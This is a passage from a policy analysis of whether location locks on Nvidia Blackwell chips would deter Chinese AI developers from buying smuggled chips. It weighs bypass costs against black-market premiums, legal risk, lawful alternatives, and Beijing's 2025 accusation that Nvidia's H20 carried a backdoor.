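| 20 | $1.4 million | 714% |
| 300 | $21 million | 48% |
| 2,860 | $200 million | 5% |

The lock would raise the price of a typical black-market order of 200 or 300 chips by about half or more, but would barely raise the cost of a cluster the size DePue estimated for Kimi K3. It could drive out many small buyers and leave the trade to the companies that US officials worry about most.

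The calculation assumes that the bypass, once developed, works on every chip. If each chip also needed $20,000 of individual work, the total cost for the large cluster would be $67 million, or $23,500 a chip. That is a third of the price of the chips, which could matter to a start-up, but less than half of the likely black-market premium in late 2025.

Brokers could also pay for the bypass and resell it. A broker that sold 2,000 chips could recover $10 million by charging $5,000 more per chip, so a buyer of 20 chips would pay only $100,000 extra. Most smuggled chips probably pass through middlemen, so many buyers could use such a service if it existed, though it is speculative whether any broker would offer one.

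The premiums are better documented. At the early-December price in China, a B300 cost at least $187,000 more than in the United States. That difference is more than 50 times the per-chip cost of the bypass in a large cluster.

Some buyers will pay a high premium for a Blackwell in China, but they would also have to pay for bypassing the location check. They would presumably offer less for a chip that might not work, which would reduce the premium. The bypass would cost so much less than the premium that cost alone probably wouldn't stop a well-funded developer.

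Buyers also seem to tolerate inconvenience. If the reports about DeepSeek's rebuilt servers and Moonshot's scattered ones are accurate, both companies accepted hardware that was awkward to use and had no warranty. But accepting a rebuilt server is a much smaller step than accepting one with a working location lock, because the buyer can test a rebuilt server in a day and then has an ordinary machine.

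### Why a large buyer might refuse

A developer that relied on a bypass would worry that it might fail during a training run lasting months. The direct cost of an interruption would be small. At about $2 per chip-hour, 2,860 idle chips would cost $137,000 a day, or $1.9 million for two weeks. Developers also save copies of a model as it trains, so they would lose little finished work. But they release new models every few months, so a two-week delay could matter more to them than the $2 million.

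A permanent failure would be much worse. Each percentage point of probability that a $200 million cluster stops for good adds $2 million to the buyer's expected loss, so a 5% risk would add $10 million, as much as the supposed bypass would cost. At 50%, the expected loss would be $100 million, and few boards would approve the purchase. Buyers don't know these probabilities in advance, and the first company to try would face the most uncertainty. If its cluster ran for a year without trouble, others would find the decision easier.

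If Nvidia found out how a bypass worked, it could fix the flaw in later chips, and a new generation would probably have a different lock. A company that wanted to keep up with its rivals might also have to pay the $10 million several times, with no guarantee of success each time.

The loss of Nvidia's support is a weak objection for buyers of rebuilt servers, who could hardly expect support and have already accepted going without it. It is a stronger objection for a foreign subsidiary or data center that has a normal relationship with Nvidia, but these buyers would normally keep the chips where they declared them, so they would have no location lock to bypass.

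Disabling a location lock would worsen the buyer's legal position. A company that rents smuggled chips from a Chinese data center can say it did not ask where they came from, which is a weak defence, but it could hardly claim ignorance if it had paid specialists to disable the lock. More employees would also know, and any of them could talk to reporters. For both reasons, a developer would probably prefer to have a broker or data-center company do the work, as in the reported K3 arrangement, in which two other firms held the chips.

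The most important reason for a large buyer to refuse is that alternatives already exist. Several large internet companies have each received about 10,000 licensed H200s. That many H200s have the computing power of about 4,000 B200s, more than DePue's best estimate for K3. A company with such a stock can train a leading model without breaking American law, and would have little reason to risk buying locked chips. Huawei's chips are another alternative, though training on them is harder.

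Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, and the November rule has restricted rentals. Chips with location checks become more attractive each time Washington removes a lawful alternative, so the effect of the checks depends partly on what Chinese companies can still buy or rent legally.

Buyers could also use the unlocked Blackwells that smugglers have already moved. Epoch AI estimates that those moved in 2025 alone would fill more than 45 clusters of 3,000 chips. They would keep working unless Nvidia could add a lock to chips already in use. Their owners could charge more for them, and developers would probably pay the higher price rather than risk buying locked ones. This estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that a lock on new chips would have little effect for a year or two.

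### Beijing's complaint about the H20

Chinese developers also have to consider their own government's suspicion of chips that foreigners can track. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, said it had met Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its chips. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that the chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. The complaint concerned the H20, and the regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about the alleged backdoor, a hidden means of access.

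Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor or kill switch. Its chief security officer, David Reber, compared such features to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for American intelligence agencies. In 1994 a researcher showed that users could shut the agencies out while still encrypting their messages, and the government abandoned the project in 1996. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* found no public evidence for the Chinese claim and suggested Reber was addressing American lawmakers at least as much as the Chinese regulator.

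Reber's comparison applies better to a lock than to a timed reply. A lock gives somebody else the power to stop the chip, and attackers would try to get that power, whereas signing a random number gives nobody access to the data of the chip's owner. The history of the Clipper Chip also supports those who expect buyers to find a way around a lock.

The timing of the complaint suggests a motive other than security. The Chip Security Act had been introduced less than three months earlier and was not law, and Washington had just allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales. Chinese officials may have mistaken a proposed feature for an existing one, or may have wanted a reason to steer companies towards Chinese chips. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

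The accusation did not stop Chinese developers from using the H20. Moonshot reportedly ran K3 on H20s for its users in July 2026, a year after the regulator's complaint, and wanted more of them. Beijing then approved some imports of Nvidia's H200s. This suggests that officials and developers can tolerate suspicions about an Nvidia chip if they need it enough. But the H20s were legal, the alleged tracking was unproven, and a shutdown while serving users does less damage than one during training.

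Locked chips would give the regulator a much better case, since they would have a feature that it had accused Nvidia of hiding. A company that planned to list its shares, as Moonshot does, would have to explain to Chinese officials why its main cluster contained equipment that an American company could switch off. If the company had disabled the lock, it could argue that the danger was gone, but it would have to show the officials how it knew. Beijing could also ban such chips, and its reaction to the chip bills in July was hostile.

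### Which developers would still buy

The large groups have the least need to bypass location checks, although they have the most money to do it. ByteDance has its Malaysian arrangement, it and Tencent received licensed H200s, and both, like Alibaba, have lawful supplies of other Nvidia products to protect. Even if the November rule makes new rentals hard to get, they could probably keep using what they have for some time. They would be more likely to use locked chips through a Chinese data center that had bought them than to buy and unlock the chips themselves.

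DeepSeek and Moonshot are more likely buyers, because the reports about them already describe restricted chips inside China. They also have fewer lawful alternatives than the large groups and enough capital to pay for a bypass. Moonshot's search for chips in Europe and its cancelled deal in Indonesia suggest that even Moonshot would rather rent, and it would probably turn to locked chips only after it had run out of companies to rent from. MiniMax and Ant Group also used Blackwells, if DePue is right, but no public evidence places those chips in China, so it is unknown whether either company would use smuggled ones.

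A check that only reported a chip's location would hardly affect any of these companies, except through the price of chips and the number of sellers. A check that locked the chip probably would, and uncertainty about its reliability might deter all of them for a few months. After that, the outcome would depend on whether somebody had a bypass that worked on thousands of chips at once. A company that had raised several billion dollars could pay for such a bypass out of the premium it already pays for ordinary Blackwells.
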